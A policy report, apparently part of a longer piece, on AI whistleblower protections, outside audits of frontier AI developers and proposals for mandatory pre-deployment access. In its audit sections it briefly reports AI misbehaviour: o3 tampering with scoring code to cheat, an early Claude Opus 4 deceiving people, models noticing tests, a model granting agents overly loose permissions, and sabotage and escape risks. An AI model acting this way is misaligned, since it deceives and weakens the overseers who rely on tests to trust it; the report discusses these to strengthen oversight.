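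Workers could miss the deadline for an initial complaint without realizing it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit of six years, or three from discovering the facts, whichever is later, but this limit applies to lawsuits. The bill borrows its rules for the initial complaint from an aviation law that gives workers 90 days, and a worker who missed that deadline might never reach court.

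The bill's protection for reports of danger is also weaker than it first appears, because it covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, not the danger alone. Gitau and colleagues, whose organisations campaign for stronger protection, say that no comparable federal law has this condition and that employers could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. They probably overstate the burden slightly, because a worker would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. A worse problem is that the first person to raise an alarm may have no failure to report yet. If an engineer warns her manager on Monday and he fires her that afternoon, the company could argue that it hadn't had time to respond. Deleting the "failure to appropriately respond" condition would fix this.

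Even a corrected bill wouldn't have helped Kokotajlo, because he wanted to warn the public and the bill protects only reports to officials and managers. A company could still make staff promise not to criticise it in public. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to ban agreements that discourage protected reports, and to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

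In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already includes them. The amendment's advantage over the original bill is that it is more likely to get a vote.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft of a much larger bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Most of its whistleblower section matches Grassley's, but it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law and drops the separate protection for reporting security weaknesses. It covers reports of danger by referring to the rules for federal employees. That avoids the "failure to respond" condition, but an employer might argue that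 a private worker can't make a disclosure under rules written for civil servants. Writing the danger standard into the bill itself would be safer.

The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This could include SB 53's whistleblower rules, while the New York and Illinois rules would probably survive because they apply to employers in general. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as raising the leading state protections to a national standard. It would do so for most states, but some Californians could lose protection if courts read the cross-reference narrowly.

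| Law or proposal | Who it protects | Is a legal danger enough? | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Only if it results from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers |
| New York labour law | Employees and individual contractors, past and present | Yes | Supervisors, public bodies |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes | Supervisors, board members, government agencies |
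| EU directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and others | No, but ignoring a danger may be a breach | The company, authorities, and the public in some cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, past and present | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly | Managers, regulators, attorney general, Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Employees and contractors, past and present | Probably | Managers, regulators, attorney general, Congress |

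None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of Grassley's bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. But Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, showed no action between its introduction in May 2025 and June 2026.

The defence bill was still before Congress in early December. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows that senators filed dozens of amendments to it, which the Senate ordered "to lie on the table", meaning that it could take them up later.

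Part of the Great American AI Act has become a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a July announcement from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, lists audits, incident reports and risk frameworks among the bill's requirements, but not whistleblower protection. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Supporters of whistleblower protection should check that it isn't dropped when lawmakers split or combine these bills.

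### Does whistleblowing work?

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

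Money seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. People who expose fraud against the American government can claim a share of what it recovers, and such cases are common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Industries differ in other ways, but a 2021 study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos examined court rulings that changed the expected rewards and also found that larger rewards led to more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of these lawsuits, which suggests that the extra cases weren't mostly frivolous.

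Protection from financial hardship also seems to encourage reporting. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers made more complaints about workplace safety when unemployment benefits became more generous. This supports the idea that people who notice a danger weigh what they would lose by reporting it.

These findings apply only partly to AI. The fraud study covers only detected frauds, and its authors later estimated that about two-thirds go undetected. Fraud is also illegal and often leaves money to recover. A warning that prevents a catastrophe produces no fine for the whistleblower to share, so Congress couldn't simply copy the reward system. It could instead pay a fixed award for reports that an agency finds valuable, but none of the three proposals does this.

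There is little good evidence about AI staff themselves. Some insiders will speak, as Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI did, but those sources spoke anonymously and to a reporter. OpenAI's retreat in 2024 shows that publicity can quickly change a company's contracts, but it doesn't show that an insider's warning can stop a dangerous model.

### Shares, visas and small teams

Doubling lost pay may not cover what a worker loses at an AI company, where most of her wealth may be in shares. Suppose the engineer earns $400,000 a year and finds a new job after nine months. Her lost pay is $300,000, so she would receive $600,000. If she also lost $2 million in shares, her losses would total $2.3 million, leaving her $1.7 million worse off unless the court counted the shares. A court might count them, since Grassley's bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" and lets courts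 order other remedies. But Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court could treat the value of a private company's shares as speculative. They want a sentence stating explicitly that taking back equity is a form of retaliation.

A payment of $600,000 or even $3 million won't deter a company with billions in revenue. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company that takes in $5 billion a year.

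Foreign staff who are fired may also have to leave the United States before they can sue. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual work visa for skilled staff, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave the country. Under Grassley's bill, they might have to wait 180 days before suing. Gitau and colleagues would ban threats to a worker's immigration status as a form of retaliation. That would help against explicit threats, but the 60 days would still start after an ordinary dismissal. Letting workers stay temporarily while a complaint is pending would be more useful.

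Narrow definitions of who is protected can exclude many people. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the whistleblower law that followed the Enron scandal, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary rather than the listed parent company. Congress and the Supreme Court later widened coverage. Outside evaluators of AI models could be excluded in a similar way, because the developer whose model they test often doesn't employ or pay them.

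Protecting insiders who report a danger makes the most difference when few people know about it, as may happen in a small team that relies on AI agents for much of its research. If each of ten insiders independently has a 5% chance of reporting the danger, the chance that at least one will is 40%. If better protection raises each person's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report rises to 89%. With 200 insiders, a report is almost certain at either rate. These figures are too optimistic for a loyal team, because its members don't decide independently.

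Compartments also weaken protection when the engineer sees the logs but isn't allowed to know what the safety team did about them. She can't easily form a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond, so her employer could use its own secrecy to defeat her claim under Grassley's bill.

### Leaks and mistaken alarms

Companies reasonably fear that a whistleblower will give away secrets. A report to one competent agency carries much less risk than a leak to the press, because the agency can check the claim and keep the details confidential. Grassley's bill is looser than necessary because it protects disclosures to any of more than 500 members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they safeguard technical information. A secure office with technical staff would be a better first recipient.

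Reporting to an agency reduces the unilateralist's curse, because the employee only prompts someone else to look instead of deciding for everybody that a secret should be published. For the same reason, public disclosure makes more sense as a last resort, roughly as the EU treats it, than as a right to go to the press first.

Staff who report danger will sometimes be wrong. A reasonable-belief standard deliberately protects honest mistakes, because few people would report anything if they had to be certain. The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on how the agency responds. Asking for a week's logs costs the company little, whereas halting a training run on an anonymous tip could cost it millions. The risk of mistakes is therefore a much better reason to check reports before acting on them than to deny protection to the people who make them.

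A company might also worry that a poor performer will file a report to avoid being fired. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, which would make this more tempting. But the company could rebut the presumption with evidence, such as bad reviews from before the report, so the burden on a well-run employer seems acceptable.

### What the owner still controls

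A whistleblower law can protect an engineer who reports a danger, yet do nothing about the danger itself. Her managers may listen to her, keep her in her job and still let the model train its successor. If she reports the danger to the attorney general but the company has broken no law, the attorney general may have no power to stop it.

An owner can also make reports less likely. He can choose loyal people for the most sensitive work, divide it so that nobody sees the whole, and move an engineer who has doubts to a harmless project with the same pay and title. That move might count as retaliation, but the engineer would struggle to show what she had lost. At a private company, the owner may also decide who can sell shares and when. OpenAI's documents in 2024 gave it the power to exclude former staff from share sales, which could leave them with equity they couldn't sell.

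Internal reporting channels are weakest when the concern is about the owner. SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors, but at SpaceX, Musk can replace those directors. Theranos staff who raised concerns with their superiors had the same difficulty with Holmes. Reporting to the owner's appointees can still help correct mistakes the owner would want to fix, but it probably won't change decisions the owner has already made.

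Published policies let employees and outsiders see weaknesses in a reporting channel before anyone needs it. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its agreements. The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2025 safety index that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies assessed to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic promised in the 2024 version of its scaling policy that non-disparagement clauses wouldn't stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Such a promise can protect public criticism that American law doesn't, but a company can usually change its own policy.

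There is some evidence that internal reporting is useful in ordinary companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied hotline records from more than 1,000 American firms and found in 2020 that those with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Many reports may mean that staff trust the system, so a regulator shouldn't treat a high number as proof of bad conduct. A developer that receives no reports at all deserves more suspicion, especially if it employs hundreds of people.

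A useful policy would cover contractors and visiting evaluators, guarantee that reporting won't affect anyone's equity or access to share sales, and set a deadline for answering the person who raised the concern. It would also name someone outside the owner's control to receive complaints about the owner. The Right to Warn letter asked for an independent organisation to fill this role, and a developer could appoint one without waiting for Congress.

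## How outside examiners get access and what they can establish

A whistleblower can tell outsiders where to look, but someone who doesn't answer to the owner still has to test the model and read the records. That requires third-party access, which lets an examiner from outside the developer use the model, see its safety records or talk to staff. The examiner may carry out an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves, or an audit, which is a broader, independent check of whether the developer follows the safety practices it describes and whether its safety claims are true.

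*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside examinations as of December 2025. Developers took part voluntarily, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and confidential contracts usually set the terms. Because the developer has to agree to each step, an owner who wants a favourable report has many chances to get one without lying.

### The course of an examination

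The developer first chooses an examiner, which can be a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK's AI Security Institute, a specialist evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research, or a commercial audit firm. An owner can pick a firm that knows little about AI, or one that helped design the safeguards it will check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and might gain from stricter standards, but the advice is sound. An owner with several companies can reward a friendly auditor through another company, so the disclosure should cover all of the owner's companies. Outsiders should also be suspicious if a company changes examiners soon after a bad report.

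The two sides then agree on which models and risks the examiner will cover, and what will stay confidential. A narrow scope is probably the easiest way to weaken an examination, because the final report can still be entirely true. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for one version of this, in which the examiner checks the best-behaved product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. Suppose a company has 52 internal models, the number that leaked from xAI, and one of them is dangerous. An examiner who tests five at random has a 9.6% chance of including it, but an owner who picks the five can reduce that chance to zero. Readers should be suspicious of a report that names the models tested but omits how many others exist.

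After signing the contract, the developer has to give the examiner access to its systems. It can do so late, limit how many questions the examiner may put to the model each day, or take a week to answer an email. Readers could infer most of this from the dates, so a report should give the day access began, the day it ended and the day of release.

During testing, the developer may be able to watch which questions the examiner asks and train the model to pass them next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments that the developer can't observe. The developer could also give the examiner a different version from the one in use, much as Theranos ran its accuracy tests on other manufacturers' machines. An examiner can check for this by asking both versions the same large set of questions and comparing how often each answer comes up. This works only if the examiner can reach the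 version in use, which for an internal model means access inside the company.

Examiners can use records and interviews to check whether staff follow the company's policies, but an owner can coach employees, send a lawyer to sit in on interviews, or hand over only flattering documents. Identical phrases from several employees may be a sign of coaching, and gaps in numbered records could mean that documents are missing. Computing records are harder to fake consistently. If the known projects account for only 70% of the chip time a company used last quarter, the examiner should ask what the other 30% was for.

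When the examiner writes up the results, the developer normally gets to correct factual errors and remove secrets, and it can use that opportunity to soften the conclusions. Readers can't judge a redacted passage, but the examiner can state whether the missing material would change the conclusion and whether the developer had to approve the text. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which disclosed the company's redactions, is a good example.

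Finally, the developer can fix a reported problem, dispute it or quietly do nothing. A dated list of findings that records any fix and the result of a retest by the same examiner would make inaction visible.

A developer can also refuse access partway through an audit. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should then draw an adverse inference, treating an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company. They cite financial auditing standards, which require an auditor who can't get enough evidence to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. That seems the right default here too, as long as someone neutral can settle disputes about whether a refusal was justified.

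### From querying a model to inspecting the company

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full explanation of why the level of access matters. With black-box access, an examiner can send requests to a model and read its answers, but can't see how it produces them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, lets the examiner try new requests, and carries less risk than stronger access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

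Black-box tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it can't. A working attack on a test computer proves that the model can write one, but a failure may only mean that the examiner asked badly or that the model held back.

Examiners can also miss rare behaviour, such as Mythos Preview starting agents with overly loose permissions. If a model did something in 0.01% of its outputs, an examiner who sampled 1,000 outputs would have a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once, and would need to sample about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The test requests would also have to resemble real internal work.

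Grey-box access also gives the examiner a partial view of the model's workings. The examiner might read the reasoning the model writes before answering, see the probability it assigns to each possible next word, or switch off its safety filters. The reasoning sometimes shows that the model has recognised a test, which is a reason to distrust its good behaviour. Switching off the filters shows how dangerous the model would be if someone got past them.

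With white-box access, the examiner can work directly with the model's weights. The examiner can calculate which small changes to a request make a forbidden answer more likely, rather than guess which wording will get past a safeguard. The examiner can also train the model a little further on a dangerous task. If the model improves very quickly, it probably had most of the ability already, and its earlier failures were weak evidence of its limits. If it still performs poorly after a serious attempt to train it, the claim that it lacks the ability is much stronger.

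Even the weights don't show what the company does with the model. For that, Casper and colleagues want what they call "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results. An examiner checking internal use also needs the logs, a list of the permissions staff have given the model, and interviews with those staff.

| The developer's claim | Least access that can support it | What could still be wrong |
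|---|---|---|
| The model can find software flaws | Black-box | Very little, once it has found some |
| The model can't help make a biological weapon | White-box, including further training | Someone may find a better way to draw out the ability |
| The filters stop dangerous requests | Grey-box, with the filters on and off | New attacks; a stolen copy would have no filters |
| Staff use internal models as the policy says | Logs, permissions and interviews | Teams the examiner didn't sample |
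| There has been no undisclosed large training run | Complete computing records | Tampered records |
| The model has no hidden goals | None yet | Tests and records can only make hidden goals less likely |

An examiner can have deep access to a model without taking away a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues suggested letting examiners run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers, or having them work on site. Companies considering a merger already use a similar arrangement called "clean teams", whose members see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could misuse them. The UK institute and Anthropic have tried software that protects both the model and the examiner's questions, though according to Brundage and colleagues only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Examiners can already work on site, so a developer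 can't claim that secrecy rules out deep access, although it can fairly insist on background checks and penalties for leaks.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and independence into four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's conclusions. They estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length and likely cost | What auditors can catch | What they would probably miss |
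|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
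| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend the first level for every frontier developer and, soon, the second level for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought the second would be practical by the middle of the year, the third possibly in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began immediately.

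Auditors at the first two levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. This is a poor assumption for a lone developer, whose owner can order staff to hide a model and dismiss anyone who objects, though it may be reasonable for a developer with a working board and a habit of publishing bad news. A regulator who distrusts an owner therefore needs at least the third level, which isn't ready. In the meantime, full computing records and unannounced interviews would be worth adopting from the higher levels, because they make it harder to hide a large project.

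Cost isn't a good reason to refuse an outside audit. A first-level audit would add at most 0.5% to the $120 million minimum cost of training a model above California's threshold, and a $1 million audit would add about 0.8%. Staff time and delay could cost a developer more than the auditor's fee.

A developer can change a model the day after the examiner leaves, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each report list the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. They also propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, examining major training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the model's everyday behaviour automatically. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so those methods also have to improve.

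### What recent examinations found

The American and British government institutes have had some of the deepest access. In 2025 the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguard prototypes, a version of the model that complied with any request, and the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI said some led to fixes. CAISI, the American institute, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

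These accounts come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. But the pattern isn't limited to OpenAI, since Brundage and colleagues also credit the two institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release.

METR's work shows that outside examiners who get more access can have less freedom to publish. In spring 2025 METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models before their release. It estimated that o3 tried to cheat on 1–2% of its attempts at tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored it. For GPT-5 that summer, OpenAI also let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. This information let METR reach the broader conclusion that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk from the kinds of autonomous behaviour METR examined. But because some of the information was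 sensitive, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before METR published it. METR disclosed this requirement, so readers could take it into account.

METR has also reviewed a company's own argument instead of testing the model from scratch. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on whether its models might sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, though it criticised some of the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach their lowest level. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and OpenAI changed its practice.

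Apollo Research, which looks for scheming in AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. That version deceived people so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and said it had since largely fixed the problem. Apollo hadn't examined the final version, so the evidence for the fix came from Anthropic and was less convincing than a second test by Apollo would have been.

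Early in 2026, Apollo had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. This was more useful than a cautious pass, because readers could see that the examination hadn't settled the question. Anthropic released the model anyway, and no rule required it to wait.

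Outsiders can find problems that a capable developer has missed, sometimes within weeks. Nobody knows how often they miss serious problems, because there is no complete list to compare with their findings. System cards often leave out an examiner's methods, and sometimes the examiner's name. The companies in these cases invited the examiners and allowed unfavorable findings to be published, so the results may not apply to an owner who would do neither.

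### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a federal review of advanced models. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

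Press reports, including an AP story carried by Newsday (2026), place the 30 days before public release. Under the order itself, they come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", which could be much earlier. For Mythos Preview, a 30-day review before the limited release in April would have started on 8 March, when Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for 12 days. The 30 days do not begin at all if a developer keeps a model in-house.

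The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon, or that evades its monitors, might not qualify. The order also rules out using it to create a compulsory licence, and it doesn't say what happens if the government finds a serious danger on day 29.

The government has other powers, however. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to a cyber model. A company that knows officials can use export controls this way may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. But these controls restrict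 who may receive a model, so they do little to control one that stays inside the company.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told AP that the order was a step in the right direction but gave the NSA's director too much discretion. He feared that the government could use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Outsiders would struggle to detect such bias, because the White House decided not to publish the framework and only companies that might take part would see the details. Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who decides, how a company can appeal or what follows a bad result.

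### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, for which Elon Musk signed. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
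2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls. The board committee should also meet by then to review compliance, but in the text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting.

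Auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet the deadline for hiring one and receive the first findings a year later. The auditor is also due a month before the minimum standards are, and may at first have nothing agreed to check against. Since each company sets its own standards, one could pass an audit against weak ones.

Desai points out that the accord sets no rules on who qualifies as an independent auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could comply with audits of very different quality. Nothing in the accord stops Musk from choosing SpaceX's auditor as well as the directors who receive the auditor's report.

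There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called them "morally binding" and told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. The examinations by METR, Apollo and the government institutes suggest he was too pessimistic.

A task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its charter took effect on 15 October and gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It plans a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or a "failure to take responsibility", but the first meeting discussed no new laws or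 rules. Without a penalty, the force of the warning depends on the government's other powers over a company, such as restricting its exports or withholding contracts.

Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a largely positive step towards self-regulation. Its main strength is speed, since six large developers should have auditors and written standards four months after the signing, which is faster than most legislation. The industry may go further. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before deployment. But Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines didn't sign the accord, and an outside examination would add most at companies that reveal little about their control.

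A signatory could close several of the gaps by itself. When it hires its auditor, it could publish the auditor's name, any other business the auditor has with the owner, the models and internal uses the audit covers, the auditor's level of access, and the deadline for the auditor's report. It could also promise that if it ends the contract early, the auditor may explain publicly what happened.

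## Whether outside access before deployment should be mandatory

Almost every outside examination of a frontier model so far has needed the developer's consent. A law could remove that condition, but "mandatory access" can refer to several duties. A developer might have to give an examiner access to the model, wait for the examiner to finish before deploying it, or get permission to deploy it. The law also has to specify when the duty begins, which matters a great deal if the company uses a model internally for months before selling it.

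### What Europe and Illinois require

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and to reduce their systemic risks, but it lets developers use their own staff for the testing. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, normally before the models go on the European market.

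A signatory can skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it searches properly, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. That second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a reluctant developer could use it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. When a test does take place, the developer chooses the evaluator.

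Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed still has to satisfy the AI Office that it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Office has also been able to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is inadequate or the Office suspects a systemic risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Office's approval to release a model.

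Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These audits are scheduled by date, so a developer could start using a model in February and selling it in April, and the auditor might not see it until the autumn.

### Proposals in Congress

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before the developer puts it on the market. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the developer wouldn't need approval and could ignore the agency's advice. The bill also leaves open what happens if the tests aren't finished within 21 days.

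The minimum fine for withholding access is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. A large developer might find that cheaper than a delay, although a court could set a higher fine.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, reportedly called for 45 days' access before release. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

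In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the strictest rule. Their bill, as summarised in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour. A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

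The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House, relies on independent auditors. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers, require them to disclose their owners to the Commerce Department, and have Congress's audit office check each year that the auditors remain independent of the industry. Representative Franklin, a supporter, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. The bill could therefore cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which the state laws mostly exempt because it has little revenue.

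Cruz has also been negotiating a bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators hadn't agreed on who would run the safety tests.

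Politico published Anthropic's own proposal in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that to block a model's release or use, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws after critics said it went too far.

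| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Who examines | Power to block | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Placing a model on the EU market | Evaluators the developer picks; the AI Office if it has cause | The Office can restrict or withdraw a model | In force; the code is voluntary |
| Illinois law | The calendar, once a year | An independent auditor | The law relies on fines | Audits start in 2028 |
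| Warner, July | 21 days before release | National Security Agency | None | Not passed |
| Warner, September | 45 days before release, as reported | Federal government | No veto reported | Blocked on 29 September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Deployment of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Yes, until the developer complies | In the Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Being a large frontier developer | Independent auditors who meet federal standards | Easier than under Anthropic's draft | In a House committee |
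| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Having a model with the most advanced capabilities | Not agreed | Yes, with a court challenge | Not introduced by the election |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who register themselves | Only through a court | Circulating, under revision |

The proposals that include a power to block deployment differ mainly in who has to prove what. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a developer must wait until it has complied. Cruz's draft would let the government act first and defend itself in court afterwards, while Anthropic's would require the government to win in court first. Anthropic's version is especially hard to use because it requires the danger to be imminent. An examiner may be able to show that a model can help build a weapon, but is unlikely to know that somebody is about to build one.

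Cruz has only partly explained in public why he stopped Warner's bill. On the day he stopped it, he told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated by the lack of bipartisan agreement on his own bill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). That explains why his committee hadn't voted, but not why he objected to Warner's bill. At a hearing in May 2025, he had argued more broadly that the United States should beat China by innovating faster and shouldn't burden developers with European-style rules. His own draft includes a power to block a model, so he can't be opposed to all such powers.

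### Why volunteers aren't enough

In September 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that audits must be compulsory and independent. It argued that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. This is a serious weakness with a lone developer, because an owner with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. OceanGate, for example, refused independent classification. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines never signed the White House accord.

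Mandatory access has limits too, because a company that grants access only to avoid a fine may give the examiner as little as the law allows. METR and the government institutes learned a lot partly because the developers wanted them to. But outsiders can infer very little from a refusal under a voluntary system, since a company can have many reasons to decline. If access were mandatory, refusing would break the law and give the regulator grounds to investigate further.

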